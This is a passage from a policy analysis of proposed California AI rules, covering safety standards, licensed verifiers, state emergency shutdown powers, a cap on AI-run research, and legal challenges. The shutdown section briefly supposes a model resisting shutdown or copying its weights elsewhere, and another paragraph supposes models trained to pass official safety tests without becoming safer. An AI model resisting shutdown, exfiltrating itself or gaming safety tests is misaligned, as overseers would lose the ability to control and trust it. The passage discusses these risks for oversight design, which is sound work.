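The state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency. The Governor of California announced that all AI companies would have to follow them, but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency, says they would apply to major developers of advanced models. In the Governor's collection of endorsements, *What they are saying* (2026), AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing, welcomed a recommendation that heavy spending on AI research should be enough to make a company a large developer, whatever its revenue.

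A state standard could settle the question that SB 53 leaves to Birch. For example, it could require extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on an approved biology test when given five attempts at each question. Birch could then no longer release its model without those safeguards, even if its own framework allowed it.

Critics can object that nobody knows enough to choose such numbers. Ziosi and colleagues warn in the Carnegie study that a premature response can entrench ineffective policies. Developers might also train their models to do well on an official safety test without making them safer. A standard set too low would be worse for safety than none if companies treated it as permission to release.

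One reply is that the state could start with the rules that are easier to write and add thresholds as tests improve. Officials don't need a theory of biological risk to require isolated test environments, reliable logs and someone to watch them, and such precautions might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and strongly supports the plan, adds that drafts already exist, and that the report approvingly cites those of a group called Guidelight AI Standards. The objection remains strong against numerical thresholds for biological risk, but is much weaker against rules on containment and security.

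#### Licensed verifiers

Independent verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess developers continually. They would need a state licence, which officials could revoke if an organisation lost its independence or expertise. Developers would have to give them enough access to models to do the work, and the state would receive the organisations' unredacted findings.

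An Illinois auditor checks whether Birch followed its own framework, while a California verifier would check whether Birch met the state's standards. The verifier would also write the test procedure, so Birch would lose control over the test. According to Wiblin, companies would have to prove that they comply, and a court could require that proof before they develop their models any further. This would reverse the current burden of proof, since the Attorney General now has to prove a breach from documents that the developer holds.

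The agency has not fully solved the problem of who pays the verifiers. It recommends that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies, the main feature of the Gujarat experiment. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who selects and pays the verifiers. Wiblin concedes that there are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every laboratory in depth. If the state required verification before release while verifiers were still scarce, the release of a safe model might be delayed for months.

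#### Emergency shutdown

Each developer would need a plan for shutting down its models, and an independent verifier would check it. According to Wiblin, the developer would have to test how a shutdown could fail, for instance because the model resisted or copied its weights elsewhere, or because an outsider got hold of the controls. *California moves to wrest the AI off switch from companies*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, adds that developers would make these plans with their cloud providers. The plans would cover stopping training runs, disabling agents and restricting access.

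The developer would normally act first. If it failed or refused to act, officials could order a shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The developer would have to obey at once, but could challenge the order in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Neither SB 53 nor SB 1047 gave officials this power.

An official could shut down a model by mistake. If a hospital or a payment network depended on it, the harm would begin before a court could review the order. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for corporate risk officers, argues that such a power is hard to use well unless the law specifies what evidence triggers it and who may act on it. A government could also threaten a shutdown to punish a company it disliked. Governments do sometimes single out AI companies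 in the name of security. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration tried to put Anthropic on a federal blacklist of "supply chain risk" companies, and a federal judge blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy* (2026).

The agency answers that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, such as cutting a model's internet access, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its guidance. The Anthropic case also suggests that courts can check an abuse of power, though a company could lose weeks of business first.

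Someone might accept many mistaken orders because a disaster could cost far more than an order. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that an average order costs the company and its customers $2 billion, and that an order issued in time prevents a $300 billion disaster. The power is then worth having if more than 1 order in 150 prevents such a disaster. But at that rate officials would be wrong 149 times for each time they were right, and they would probably lose public support, and perhaps the power itself, long before they prevented a disaster. The case for the power is therefore much stronger if officials use it rarely and on good evidence.

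A shutdown order would also not affect some copies. Al Bayan reports that the agency admits it is hard to disable models already running on independent servers. If Birch published its weights, the state could order Birch to stop running the model, but thousands of other people would still have it.

#### A cap on AI-run research

The most far-reaching recommendation concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. If officials judged the risk unacceptable, they could cap that share. The Governor's office and Wiblin both describe this as a power to set limits, which the state might never use, though Bullock described it as a ban. No law described above gives a government this control over how a developer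 uses its own computers.

A cap would depend on the definition of AI research. An engineer might use a company's model both to speed up the company's training software and to fix its billing system. A company near its limit would have good reason to label the training work as ordinary software work. Wiblin raises this problem himself and wants help from people who know how companies train frontier models.

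A cap on the share of a company's chips that AI systems can use for research may also fail to limit the amount of research. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and its AI systems do research on 20,000 of them. A 10% cap would cut that to 10,000 chips. If the company then doubled its total to 200,000, the same cap would allow 20,000 again. More efficient algorithms could have the same effect without new chips. Officials would have to lower the share repeatedly or set an absolute limit.

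The broader objection is that a cap would slow useful research in California while laboratories elsewhere carried on. Supporters can reply that the state would impose a cap only if the risk became unacceptable, and that the quarterly reports would be valuable even without one. Ziosi and colleagues, who defend SB 53's approach, also think California will have to respond to the challenges of recursive self-improvement.

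#### When could any of this take effect?

Legislators could first introduce bills on the recommendations when they returned to Sacramento on 7 December 2026. A bill passed in the ordinary way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency bill would be faster, taking effect when the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house. A bill passed in a special session could also be faster and needs only a simple majority, but it takes effect about three months after the session ends. If a special session ended on 31 March 2027, the law would take effect around the end of June.

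Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, though a few members who dislike a strict rule could block an urgency bill. Newsom raised the possibility of a special session in September, according to Kuang, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January. Becerra has promised to put standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority into law. Wiblin points out that Becerra did not mention the cap on AI-run research.

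### Could Washington or the companies undo state rules?

Federal law could override every state measure above. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). His administration has also repeatedly suggested a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, Broadband Breakfast reports.

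An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. Congress would have to pass a law, or a court would have to strike the statute down. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon, because voters have turned against AI and members would struggle to defend replacing California's rules with weaker ones. He is an advocate reporting what he hears in Washington, and opinion there could change. Congress could instead pass AI safety legislation. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat in November and has promised to introduce such legislation.

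Court challenges look like the more immediate threat. Wiblin expects companies to argue that the new rules violate free speech, reach beyond California's borders, or deny due process in a shutdown. The free-speech argument may threaten SB 53 more than it threatens the new proposals. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they moderate certain kinds of content. A duty to describe one's safety policy partly resembles that rule, while a duty to isolate a test environment regulates conduct. California would answer that facts about dangerous products differ from opinions about political speech.

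The argument about borders is weaker for models that companies sell in California. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise almost all the pigs. A state rule about which models Californians may buy resembles the pork rule, but a limit on research that a company conducts on computers in another state and never sells does not resemble it much.

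Companies could also leave California. The state says it is home to 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies, so it has a lot to lose. Wiblin replies that a company cannot move all its researchers in a few months, and that California's rules can also reach companies that only do business in the state. His first point holds only in the short run, since a company that dislikes the rules in 2027 could open its next laboratory in Texas. It would still have to meet California's standards for the models it sells to Californians, but state officials would find it much harder to inspect the Texas laboratory or limit how it used its chips.
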